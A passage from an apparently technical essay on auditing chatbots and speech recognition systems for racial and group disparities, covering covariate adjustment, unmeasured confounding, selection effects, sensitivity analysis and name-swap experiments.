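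The last row shows the only scenario that the developer can bring about alone. It would reduce the crude gap by 5.0 points, more than the 2.6 points by which the standardised gap falls when the auditor also holds dialect fixed. Dialect adds 25 points to the error rate on hard requests but only 4 on easy ones, and group B sends more hard requests. So part of what appeared as a difficulty effect in the first adjustment comes from the extra errors that dialect causes on hard requests.

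The data alone do not establish any of this. The third row assumes that dialect itself causes the extra errors. If people who write in dialect also tend to leave out details, teaching them standard wording might change little. Jackson and VanderWeele likewise call it "highly questionable" to treat the explained part of an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition as the effect of an intervention without accounting for confounders of the covariates. All four of their comparisons can be written as Oaxaca-Blinder decompositions when the analyst has measured and adjusted for those confounders, and the confounders are not themselves results of race or of earlier targets of intervention.

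These methods make causal claims about the covariates because the effect of group membership is hard to define. Many researchers argue that race is not a well-defined intervention, since nobody can say what it would mean to change a person's race and leave everything else the same. *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities* (2023) therefore decomposes observed gaps instead of "possibly ill-defined causal effects of group membership". *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, however, notes that an experimenter can change the race stated on a job application or assigned to a fictitious patient, and that some authors accept race as a cause without requiring that anyone could intervene on it. VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour, parents'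 appearance, genetic background and cultural context, but they see difficulties with it.

An auditor can report a standardised gap without deciding whether group membership is a cause. Pfohl and colleagues do not treat it as a direct cause of any variable in their graphs, and Jackson and VanderWeele take no position on the question.

### Adjusting for too much

Auditors worried about leaving out a relevant covariate may include every covariate on record. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) shows how this can go wrong. The paper concerns disparate impact, a US legal doctrine under which a policy can be discriminatory because it has an unjustified effect on a protected group, even if nobody intended that effect.

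The doctrine's founding case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), concerned an electricity company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded most Black employees and had little to do with job performance. A regression that controlled for having a diploma would probably have shown a smaller racial gap, hiding the effect of the disputed rule. Jung and colleagues call this included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Controlling for dialect would probably cause the same bias in an audit of a chatbot that handles dialect badly.

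The team measured the bias in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. The table gives the odds of a frisk relative to those for white people.

| Held fixed | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
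| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The second row controls for items such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some groups but which hardly predict whether a person has a weapon. To avoid this, Jung and colleagues used all the covariates to estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon and held only that risk fixed, so each covariate counted only as far as it predicted a weapon. This raised the disparity above the raw one because the white people officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, against 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic people).

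In artificial data where race played no part in the decision to frisk, the regression with every covariate correctly showed almost no racial difference. But among people of equal risk, those who were Black or Hispanic still had odds of being frisked 1.6 to 1.7 times higher, because the decisions depended on features unrelated to risk. The regression with every covariate therefore tests whether race itself influenced the decision, while comparing people of equal risk tests whether the practice treated them equally.

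An auditor could adapt the second approach by replacing the covariates with one measure of how hard each request is, such as the time a skilled person would need. Dialect would then affect the adjustment only to the extent that it made the request harder for a competent human reader. The measure has to come from outside the chatbot being audited. If the auditor estimates difficulty from the chatbot's own failures, every request it handles badly will count as hard, and the problem of the poor model returns.

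### Who decides which covariates are legitimate

Even a perfect causal graph would not determine which differences a fair comparison should adjust for. Jackson (2019), in *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research*, calls covariates "allowable" if adjusting for them is acceptable, and treats the choice as a judgement about fairness. Researchers usually allow age and sex when comparing health outcomes, and clinical need but not income when comparing medical treatment.

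The usual defence of adjusting for age and sex is that nobody can change them. Critics reply that society can still respond to them, for instance by designing treatments for older patients, and that a health system that fails to do so is responsible for the result. Jackson sees merit in both positions and would base the choice partly on which group is disadvantaged. In a US study of blood pressure, Black patients are typically younger than white patients, which makes their unadjusted results look better, so adjusting for age exposes a gap. They also have more chronic illness, partly because of barriers to earlier care, so adjusting for illness could hide a gap. Adjusting only when it will widen the gap makes finding a disparity more likely, and auditors who follow this rule should disclose that.

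Whether to adjust for difficulty also depends on the purpose of the audit. Jackson warns that if an outside body ranks clinics by their disparities without adjusting for how ill the patients are, clinics that serve the sickest people will look worst and may start to avoid them. A chatbot company ranked on unadjusted gaps would have a similar reason to discourage users with difficult requests. Adjusting for difficulty therefore makes sense when ranking companies, but the case for it is weaker when the company itself is deciding what to improve.

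Regulators in some fields have begun to decide which covariates to hold fixed. Huang and Hooker (2026) report in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that Colorado and New York require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate, and that the standard test compares prices after controlling for "legitimate rating factors". They applied such a test to 34 Illinois car insurers and found that every one charged more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes of comparable risk, by $34 to $158 a year. Because the result relies on averages by zip code and estimated race, they present it as an illustration rather than a judgement on any insurer. Even under these rules, people can dispute which factors are legitimate. Jung and colleagues note that a zip code can be relevant information or a stand-in for race.

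Most AI audits have no such rules, so researchers choose the covariates themselves. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025), an audit of classifiers that filter harmful text, compared groups only on comments that another classifier had labelled negative. This seems a reasonable way to compare like with like, provided the labelling classifier applies the same standard to each group. If it labels one group's comments negative too readily, the audit will compare milder comments from that group with harsher ones from the other. An automatically assigned task covariate can therefore introduce the kind of bias that the audit is meant to detect.

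In *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models*, an earlier workshop version of their work, Pfohl et al. (2023) leave the choice of covariates to domain experts and warn that unsuitable controls can mislead. Domain experts are well placed to judge whether dialect makes a request harder to understand, but they have no special authority on whether a developer should be responsible for understanding it. People who write in that dialect may reasonably expect a say in that decision.

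### Reporting several adjustment sets

Since reasonable people will disagree about the covariates, an auditor should report the gap under more than one set of them. The sets need to be few and chosen in advance. Ten candidate covariates can be combined in 1,024 ways, and an auditor who tries enough of them can probably find one that gives a welcome answer. Huang and Hooker want auditors to fix every design choice beforehand, and to allow for three verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. A workable rule for an AI audit would be:

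1. Before looking at the errors, sort the covariates into those that describe the task, those that are probably mediators and those that are doubtful.
2. Report the crude gap.
3. Report the gap with only the task covariates held fixed.
4. Report it again with the doubtful covariates added, and then with the mediators.
5. For each stratum, compare the model's error rate with an outside benchmark.

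In the running example, with dialect as the mediator and no doubtful covariates, the three gaps are 13.4, 2.6 and 0.0 points. How much each covariate seems to explain depends on the order in which they are added. Adding dialect after difficulty lowers the gap by 2.6 points, but holding only dialect fixed lowers the crude gap by 2.0 points, to 11.4. The auditor should therefore describe each figure as the gap with a particular list of covariates held fixed, not as the contribution of the covariate added last.

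Sometimes the choice of covariates changes the size of a disparity but not its direction. In New York, Black and Hispanic people had higher odds of being frisked under every set of controls that Jung and colleagues tried. In the chatbot example, however, the choice determines whether there is any gap on comparable requests, and readers need both figures to see that the disagreement is about dialect.

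## Unmeasured confounding

To read a standardised gap as a group effect, an auditor must assume that, within each stratum, the two groups' cases are alike in everything else that affects errors. This assumption fails if there is an unmeasured confounder, which is an unrecorded feature that affects errors and is more common in one group's cases than in the other's within the same stratum. A feature that meets only one of these conditions is not a confounder. For example, group B's users may be more likely to prefer a dark screen, but that preference does not affect the chatbot's answers.

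*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical set of test recordings in which 1 in 20 men have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise, but only 1 in 100 women do. An auditor who didn't know about the disease might conclude that the system handles men's voices badly.

### The size of the bias

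Take a hidden feature that a case either has or lacks. In stratum $s$, let $c_s$ be the error rate for group A's cases without the feature, and let $d_s$ be the number of points that the feature adds. Let $h_{gs}$ be the share of group $g$'s cases that have the feature. Suppose also that the model's error rate is $\tau_s$ points higher for group B than for group A, both with and without the feature. Then

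$$e_{As} = c_s + d_s h_{As}, \qquad e_{Bs} = c_s + \tau_s + d_s h_{Bs}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second and weighting by the standard mix gives

$$R^*_B - R^*_A = \underbrace{\sum_s w^*_s\,\tau_s}_{\text{group effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w^*_s\, d_s\,(h_{Bs}-h_{As})}_{\text{bias}}.$$

Each stratum's contribution to the bias is its share of the standard population, times the unmeasured feature's effect on error, times the difference in the feature's frequency between the groups. In the Parkinson's example there is one stratum, so its share is 1, and the frequencies differ by 4 percentage points. If the disease raised the word error rate by 30 points, men's overall rate would be 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 points higher than women's for that reason alone.

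### Unclear requests in the running example

The standardised gap in the running example is 2.6 points at the pooled mix. Suppose some requests are unclear, nobody recorded which ones, and the chatbot treats the two groups identically.

| Requests | Error rate if clear | Error rate if unclear | A: share unclear | B: share unclear | A: error rate | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | 14% | 10% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
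| Hard | 20% | 45% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 35% |

The last two columns match the error rates that the auditor observed. For example, group B's rate on hard requests is 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 20% = 35%. The bias formula gives 0.6 × 10 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 25 × 0.2 = 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 points, which is the whole standardised gap, so the group effect is zero. Whether an auditor should adjust for unclear wording depends on whether it is a mediator, but the auditor can't adjust for it without a record of it.

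A hidden feature can also mask a real group effect. If the frequencies were swapped, so that 20% of group A's easy requests and 60% of its hard ones were unclear, compared with 10% and 40% of group B's, the bias would be −2.6 points. With the same observed error rates as before, the true group effect would then be 5.2 points, twice what the auditor reports. If the true group effect were instead 1 point on easy requests and 5 points on hard ones, the auditor would find no gap in either stratum.

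Collecting more requests does not remove unmeasured confounding. With 100,000 requests per group instead of 1,000, the confidence interval for the standardised gap would shrink to about 2.3 to 2.9 points, and the auditor would be almost certain of a group effect that might not exist.

### Black and white speakers in speech recognition

The best-known case where unmeasured confounding matters is *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched 2,141 snippets from Black speakers with 2,141 from white speakers. The matching, which serves the same purpose as reweighting, gave the two sets similar distributions of age, gender and snippet duration.

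The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Every system made more errors for Black speakers. Microsoft's, the most accurate, had error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, while Apple's, the least accurate, had rates of 45% and 23%. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of Black speakers' snippets but in only 1.6% of white speakers'.

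To test whether word choice explained the gap, Koenecke and colleagues found 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both used. Averaged over the five systems, the error rates on these phrases were 19.4% for Black speakers and 9.6% for white speakers. The ratio is about two, as it was for the full snippets, but the difference is 10 points instead of 16. Publicly available language models also predicted the Black speakers' words slightly more easily than the white speakers' words. The team concluded that the systems handle the pronunciation and rhythm of African American English poorly, probably because developers trained them on too little audio from Black speakers.

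Comparing identical phrases controls only for the words spoken. The room, microphone and recorder still differed by race because the Black and white speakers came from separate projects. The Black speakers were from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a collection of interviews from several American towns and cities, and the white speakers were from Voices of California.

| Site | Group | Speakers | Recording | Median error rate | Dialect features per word |
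|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | Black | 21 | 2004, cassette | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | Black | 39 | 2016, digital | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | Black | 13 | 2016, digital | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | White | 17 | 2014, digital | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County, California | White | 25 | 2017, digital | 15% | – |

The last column counts features of African American English in 50 snippets from each of the Black sites. Error rates rise with this count, which supports the team's explanation. However, Princeville has both the strongest dialect and the only cassette recordings, so the table can't show how much each contributes to its error rate. An auditor can't standardise by project either, because each project supplied only one group.

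Koenecke and colleagues acknowledged the differences in region and equipment. They excluded interviews with poor audio and thought the remaining differences were unlikely to affect their main results.

### A reanalysis of the recordings

In CORAAL, both the language and the recording quality vary with the place where the interviews were made, a problem that Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) call "confounding by provenance" in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*. They ran Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on seven parts of the corpus from six places. Two parts were originally on magnetic tape: Princeville and an older set of interviews from Washington. The part from Manhattan's Lower East Side was digital, but the speakers had no microphone of their own. Whisper did considerably worse on these three parts than on the other four.

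Whisper's error rate on short utterances from Princeville was 56%, about twice the 25–27% at the two Georgia sites. To test whether poor recording quality caused the difference, the team ran Whisper on 316 utterances by Black residents of Princeville from a documentary about the town, shot with professional equipment. The error rate was 29.31%.

This is good evidence that recording quality matters, but it is a single comparison with several weaknesses. The film and the corpus feature different people, and those in the film may speak more carefully on camera. The filmmakers presumably kept the clearest passages. Whisper was trained on audio from the internet, so its training data might include the film, which is on YouTube. A second version of Whisper, which the team had trained further on CORAAL, made fewer errors than the original on the corpus but had an error rate of 82% on the film. If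 audio quality were the only difference between the film and the Princeville tapes, the extra training should not have raised the error rate on the film so much.

Tape does not always have such a large effect, either. For whole interviews from Washington, Whisper's error rate was 22.1% on the old tapes and 19.8% on the digital recordings. Li and colleagues found that the language itself also differed. They trained small language models on each site's transcripts, and the Princeville transcripts were the hardest for the other sites' models to predict.

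The reanalysis has no white speakers, so it cannot show how much of the 16-point racial gap came from the recordings. The bias formula gives a rough limit on the cassettes' contribution, assuming that each speaker contributed equally and that the median error rate is close to the average. Princeville supplied 21 of the 73 Black speakers (29%) and none of the white ones. Even if the cassettes caused every error in Princeville, they would account for 0.29 × 38 = 11 of the 16 points. If, more plausibly, Princeville's speakers would have done as well as Rochester's on good equipment, the cassettes would account for 0.29 × 18 = 5 points.

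A defect that affected every CORAAL recording and none of the California ones could explain more. Its frequency would differ by 100 points between the two groups, so an effect of 16 points on the error rate would be enough to produce the whole gap. The Rochester interviews also come from CORAAL, but their error rates are close to California's. This is only weak evidence against such a defect, because Rochester has just 13 speakers. The recordings probably exaggerated the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

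The interviewer is another hidden feature that can differ between projects. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) notes that speakers may shift towards standard English with an interviewer who is unfamiliar or not African American, so it uses only 48 CORAAL interviews, all by African American interviewers who were close to the speaker. If some CORAAL speakers did shift this way, the 2020 study would have understated the gap for everyday speech.

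### Speakers recorded in the same way

A better test compares groups recorded with the same equipment and procedure. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) did this with a corpus of speakers who all came from the Pacific Northwest and read words in the frame "write … today". The average error rate across four commercial systems was 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers.

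| System (2022 version) | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 10 points |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 10 points |
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 0 |

The gap is much smaller than 16 points, but better recordings are only one possible reason. Scott and colleagues point out that people show fewer dialect features when they read word lists than when they talk. Each group also had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could change the result.

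Comparing words within a single recording source also holds the source fixed. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, used only the old Washington interviews, with 68 Black speakers. They found that two common pronunciations, dropping the last consonant of a word such as "cold" and saying "-in" for "-ing", raised the word error rate by 2 to 4 points. Differences between recordings can't easily explain this, because the same speakers used both the full and the reduced forms on the same tapes. These pronunciations are only a small part of the dialect, so its total effect could be much larger.

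The largest recent comparisons use Fair-Speech, a dataset from Meta of about 26,500 voice commands by 593 people in the United States. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine models on it, and Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with all nine. Five of the models:

| Model | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 points |
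| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 points |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 points |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 points |

Whisper-large-v3 was the only model for which the confidence intervals for Black and white speakers overlapped. This may be partly due to how Ginjala and colleagues ran or scored Whisper. For the smaller Whisper-small, they measured an error rate of 10.5% for white speakers, while *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition* (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Fair-Speech, had reported 4.5%. The two papers' figures for Black speakers were much closer, at 18.6% and 17.0%.

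The Fair-Speech dataset's creators say they asked participants to respond in their own words to broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and collected the audio on mobile devices. The wording, the phone and the background noise could therefore all differ between groups. Ginjala and colleagues instead describe the participants as all reading the same sentences, and conclude that any difference in error rates must come from the sound or the model.

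Herron and colleagues checked some of these possibilities. They found little variation between speakers in the share of non-standard words, and they removed recordings with a lot of background noise. They then compared speakers who differed in only one recorded characteristic (gender, age, ethnicity, first language or socioeconomic background). Men's error rate had been about twice women's, but this difference disappeared. It was probably a composition effect, because most of the Black speakers in Fair-Speech are men. The difference between Black and white speakers remained in three models.

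Other recent work has found similar results. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) tests speech models shrunk by removing layers. Black speakers in the Fair-Speech dataset have the highest error rate at every model size and every degree of shrinking. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard English and the worst-served accent narrowed reliably in only two of the datasets.

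Together, these studies suggest that recording conditions do not explain the whole racial gap. The size of the gap is much less certain, and it varies with the system, the kind of speech and the scoring.

### Covariates that mean different things in different groups

Recording a covariate does not help if the record means something different in each group. Researchers who compare death rates between hospitals call this problem the constant risk fallacy. Suppose one hospital records even mild diabetes and another records only severe cases. Patients with recorded diabetes are then less ill on average at the first hospital. An adjustment that assumes the same risk for every patient with recorded diabetes overestimates the expected deaths at the first hospital, so that hospital looks safer than it is.

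The adjustment can then create a gap where none existed. Suppose groups A and B each send a chatbot 500 easy and 500 hard requests, and it fails on 5% of the easy requests and 30% of the hard ones for both groups. An automatic classifier labels group A's requests correctly but mistakes a fifth of group B's easy requests for hard ones, perhaps because of unfamiliar spelling.

| Label | A: requests | A: errors | B: requests | B: errors |
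|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 25 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Hard | 500 | 150 (30%) | 600 | 155 (25.8%) |
| All | 1,000 | 175 (17.5%) | 1,000 | 175 (17.5%) |

The crude gap of zero is correct, but standardising to the pooled mix of labels, 45% easy and 55% hard, gives a gap of 0.55 × (25.8 − 30) = −2.3 points, so the chatbot appears to favour group B. This bias follows from the bias formula, where the hidden feature is that a request labelled "hard" is actually easy. The feature lowers the error rate by 25 points and applies to a sixth of group B's "hard" requests and none of group A's.

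Case mix can still differ between groups after adjusting for an accurately measured covariate. A 50-word request may be long in one language and ordinary in another, so matching requests on word count would compare different kinds of task.

Speech recognition can produce covariates of this sort. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied automatic ratings of how well tutors talk to their students. On human transcripts, Black tutors' talk was of higher quality than white tutors'. On automatic transcripts this advantage was no longer evident, because the speech recogniser was less accurate for Black tutors and so were the ratings based on it. An auditor who held the automatic rating fixed would therefore compare Black and white tutors whose talk differed in actual quality.

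A covariate that predicts errors differently in each group is a warning sign of unmeasured confounding. In the table, a "hard" label adds 25 percentage points to the error rate for group A but 20.8 for group B. This gap could also reflect a real difference in how the model treats the groups, so the auditor needs to check a sample of the labels by hand.

### Selection into the test data

The way cases enter the test data can also bias an audit. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests from each group, but the auditor only sees requests that users rated. Users in both groups rate 10% of successful answers. Group A's users rate 20% of failures, and group B's users, who complain more readily, rate 40%.

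| Group | Successes rated | Failures rated | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 18.2% |
| B | 90 of 900 | 40 of 100 | 30.8% |

The apparent gap is 12.6 points, although the true gap is zero. If users behave this way on every kind of request, standardising by task leaves a false gap in every stratum. An auditor who knew the rating probabilities could correct for the selection by weighting each rated case by the inverse of its probability of being rated. Learning these probabilities requires grading a random sample of unrated requests.

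Speech researchers usually have good reasons for selecting certain recordings, but the selection limits what their results mean. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded patients and nurses in New York with the same model of wireless microphone and found that four systems were all less accurate for Black patients. But they made reference transcripts for only five Black and five white patients, chosen for long conversations with little background noise. If Black and white patients' homes usually differ in background noise, the gap in ordinary use could be larger or smaller than the study found.

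Selecting cases by the model's own errors is riskier. Herron and colleagues removed speakers whose average error rate was more than three standard deviations from the mean, reasoning that such rates probably reflect something peculiar to the speaker. If a system fails completely for some people and most of them belong to one group, removing them hides the part of the gap that matters most, even though the reasoning may be right for many of the speakers removed. An auditor who drops outliers should also report the result with them included.

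Survivorship among Claude users, where those who do badly may stop using the product, is selection of the same kind.

### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about hidden features. To compare the groups at group B's own mix, the auditor needs to know how often the chatbot would have failed on B's requests if it had treated them as it treats group A's. Without assumptions, that rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Group B's actual rate is 23.4%, so the group effect lies between −76.6 and 23.4 points. Bounds like these are always 100 points wide and include zero, however large the audit.

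Assumptions about hidden features narrow the bounds. If these features make group B's requests at least as hard as group A's in the same stratum, the group effect cannot exceed 3.4 points, the standardised gap at group B's mix. If the auditor also believes that hidden features add at most 5 points to the error rate, the group effect lies between −1.6 and 3.4 points. This result depends heavily on the 5-point limit, which the auditor cannot confirm from the data and has to defend with knowledge from outside the audit.

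### How strong would a hidden feature have to be?

Sensitivity analysis reverses the question and asks how strong a hidden feature would have to be to change the conclusion. If the feature has the same effect and the same difference in frequency in both strata, the bias is simply the product of the two. To remove the 2.6-point gap at the pooled mix, the product has to equal 2.6 points:

| Difference in frequency (B − A) | Effect on the error rate needed |
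|---|---|
| 5 points | 52 points |
| 10 points | 26 points |
| 20 points | 13 points |
| 40 points | 6.5 points |

Whether such a feature is likely is a matter of judgement, but comparing it with a recorded covariate, such as difficulty, can help. Hard requests have an error rate about 27 percentage points higher than easy ones, and their share of requests is 40 points higher in group B. A hidden feature with half that effect on the error rate and half that difference in frequency would remove the 2.6-point gap. Clarity, missing context or an unusual language could plausibly be that strong, so unmeasured confounding could explain the whole gap.

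Epidemiologists often prefer a single number, the E-value, which works with ratios. If the standardised error rates have ratio $R$, then

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

To explain the whole gap, a hidden feature must be at least $E$ times as common in one group as in the other, or multiply the error rate by at least $E$. If one of these ratios is exactly $E$, the other must be at least as large. In the running example, $R$ is 17.6 / 15 = 1.17 and $E$ is 1.6. For the 2020 speech study, $R$ is 1.84 and $E$ is 3.1, but the recording project could explain the whole gap with an effect on errors smaller than 3.1. No white speaker came from CORAAL, so the ratio of frequencies is infinite, and a project effect that multiplied errors by 1.84 would be enough.

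Experiments can supply one of the two numbers, the confounder's effect on the error rate. Ginjala and colleagues added noise as loud as the speech to the Fair-Speech recordings, which raised Qwen3-ASR's overall error rate from 4.7% to 7.4%. The model's gap between Black and white speakers was 5.7 points. Even if every Black speaker and no white speaker had recorded in noise that loud, the noise would explain only about half of the gap, provided it affects both groups' speech equally. Blanking out 30% of each recording raised the error rate much more, to 33.9%, so missing audio on that scale could explain the gap if it were about 20 points more common among Black speakers. A difference that large seems unlikely, since human transcribers had to write down every word.

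Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, build a sensitivity analysis into an audit of credit decisions. They add an artificial yes-or-no confounder at four strengths, including zero, and recompute the share of decisions that change because of gender through forbidden causal paths. In synthetic data with deliberate discrimination, the estimate was 43%. At the greatest strength, the lower end of its confidence interval was still about 21%, above their 5% threshold. This shows robustness only up to that strength, and a real audit would have to justify the limit. They also show that the estimate can fail for reasons other than confounding, since it dropped to 1.2% when the assumed causal graph left out the direct effect of gender on the decision.

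### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true gap should be zero. If the auditor still finds a gap, something other than the model's treatment of the groups is probably affecting the results.

Voices change little during middle age, so any difference in speech recognition error rates between middle-aged groups is suspicious. In Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v2 had an error rate of 7.5% for people aged 31 to 45, but 4.6% for those aged 23 to 30 and 3.7% for those aged 46 to 65. Herron and colleagues took this pattern, which their own models also showed, as a sign that the age groups differed in other ways. The pattern disappeared when they compared only people who were alike in the other recorded characteristics. If it had remained, the likely reason would have been a difference that was not recorded.

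This check assumes that the feature distorting the main comparison also differs between the control groups. If Black speakers had older phones than white speakers, while speakers of all ages had similar phones, the age groups would show no gap but the racial comparison would still be biased.

Another control is how well people understand the recordings, since they should also struggle with poor audio. Transcribers marked passages as unintelligible in 16% of the CORAAL snippets and 11% of those from California. This suggests that the CORAAL audio was somewhat worse, but it could also mean that the transcribers knew the dialect less well, in which case the control fails. Koenecke and colleagues found nearly identical results after removing all snippets with questionable content, so these passages do not explain the gap.

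### Measuring the missing feature

The most direct remedy is to record the missing feature. In the running example, raters could mark requests as clear or unclear without knowing the user's group or seeing the chatbot's answer. They could start with 100 hard requests from each group instead of all 2,000, and would find about 40 unclear ones from group A and 60 from group B. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 percentage points, enough to show that clarity varies between the groups. The auditor could then pay for more ratings, add clarity to the strata and standardise again.

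This works only if the raters judge both groups' requests by the same standard. Raters who find group B's dialect hard to follow will mark too many of its clear requests as unclear, and the constant risk fallacy returns. The adjustment also deals with only one feature at a time, so after adjusting for clarity, the auditor still has to assume that no other hidden feature matters.

In speech recognition, better measurement means recording more people from each group in the same way. Herron and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference in word error rate takes about 35 speakers per group, if individual speakers' rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. By the same formula, detecting a 5-point difference like the one in the Pacific Northwest corpus would take about 140 speakers per group, but that study had only four.

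## Giving every group the same tasks

An auditor can give the model the same tasks for both groups instead of trying to record every feature that might matter. Hidden features of the tasks, such as missing context, are then equally common in each group. In the bias formula from the previous section, $h_{Bs}-h_{As}$ is zero for every such feature, so the bias disappears without anyone having to measure these features. The comparison of identical phrases in speech recognition relied on the same idea.

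| Design | What stays the same | What changes between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name or identity swap | Task and wording | The user's name or stated identity |
| Rewritten request | Task | Wording or dialect |
| Translated benchmark | Question, as far as translation allows | Language |

### Changing only the name

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats, so a researcher can replay a real request as if someone else had sent it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, did this on six models with 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers. The researchers sorted the prompts into 66 tasks, such as debugging code or writing a cover letter, and generated responses for random names typical of women, men and four racial groups. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might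 have led the user to write a different second message.

GPT-4o rated the responses of one model, GPT-4o mini, on nine aspects of quality, including accuracy and clarity. The ratings showed no statistically significant difference by gender or race. GPT-4o also judged whether pairs of responses reflected a harmful stereotype, as when the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Chance alone produces such pairs. If the chatbot suggests each career half the time to everyone, a quarter of the pairs match the stereotype and a quarter reverse it. The team therefore subtracted the share of pairs that reversed the stereotype from the share that matched it.

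This net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model on random chats. On requests to write a story, it was above 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The racial results are less certain because human ratings of stereotypes had a correlation of only 0.34 with GPT-4o's for comparisons between Hispanic and white names, compared with 0.86 for gender.

The finding on quality is good evidence that names alone made little difference to how well ChatGPT answered, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT served all groups equally well. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that people in different groups write differently and about different topics, and that swapping names cannot detect biases that arise from this. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats. If a name added one percentage point to the error rate whenever ChatGPT had access to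 it, names would add only about 0.15 points to the gap in the logs.

### Different cues for the same group

A name is only one cue a model can use to guess who the user is. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts and three models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts were questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law. The right answer never depended on the user's race or gender.

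The team also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | How the prompt conveyed it | GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | A stored note giving the user's race | 99.3% |
| First name | A stored note giving a name such as Tyrone | 9–36%, depending on the list of names |
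| Dialect | The request itself, in African American English | 9.7% |
| Chat history | An earlier conversation with a Black user | under 2% |

If swapping names has no effect, the reason may therefore simply be that the model did not connect the name with a group. But a cue can also affect answers when the model does not connect it with a group. OLMo2-7B, one of the other models, never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than those of the other two models.

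The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues gave reliably opposite results about which race received more favourable answers or higher salaries. An auditor using a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the racial gap 32% of the time. The effects on responses were more similar between races for the same type of cue (a correlation of 0.98) than between different cues for the same race (0.66).

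One reason is that cues convey more than group membership. A first name also suggests an age and a social class. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), which also found that results depend on the cue, estimated each name's typical age from North Carolina voter records. Dialect changes the grammar and reading level of the request. A plain statement of identity adds the least extra information, but few users start a request by stating their race.

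The effect of stating an identity also depends on what the researcher measures. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which three models answered factual questions less accurately when a short biography presented the user as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the US. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), stated identity changed the pronouns and length of five models' answers but did not weaken their safety warnings. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) tested a model on the same questions under 18 stated identities. Its accuracy varied, although tests of its internal states suggested that its knowledge of the facts hardly changed.

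### Rewriting the same request

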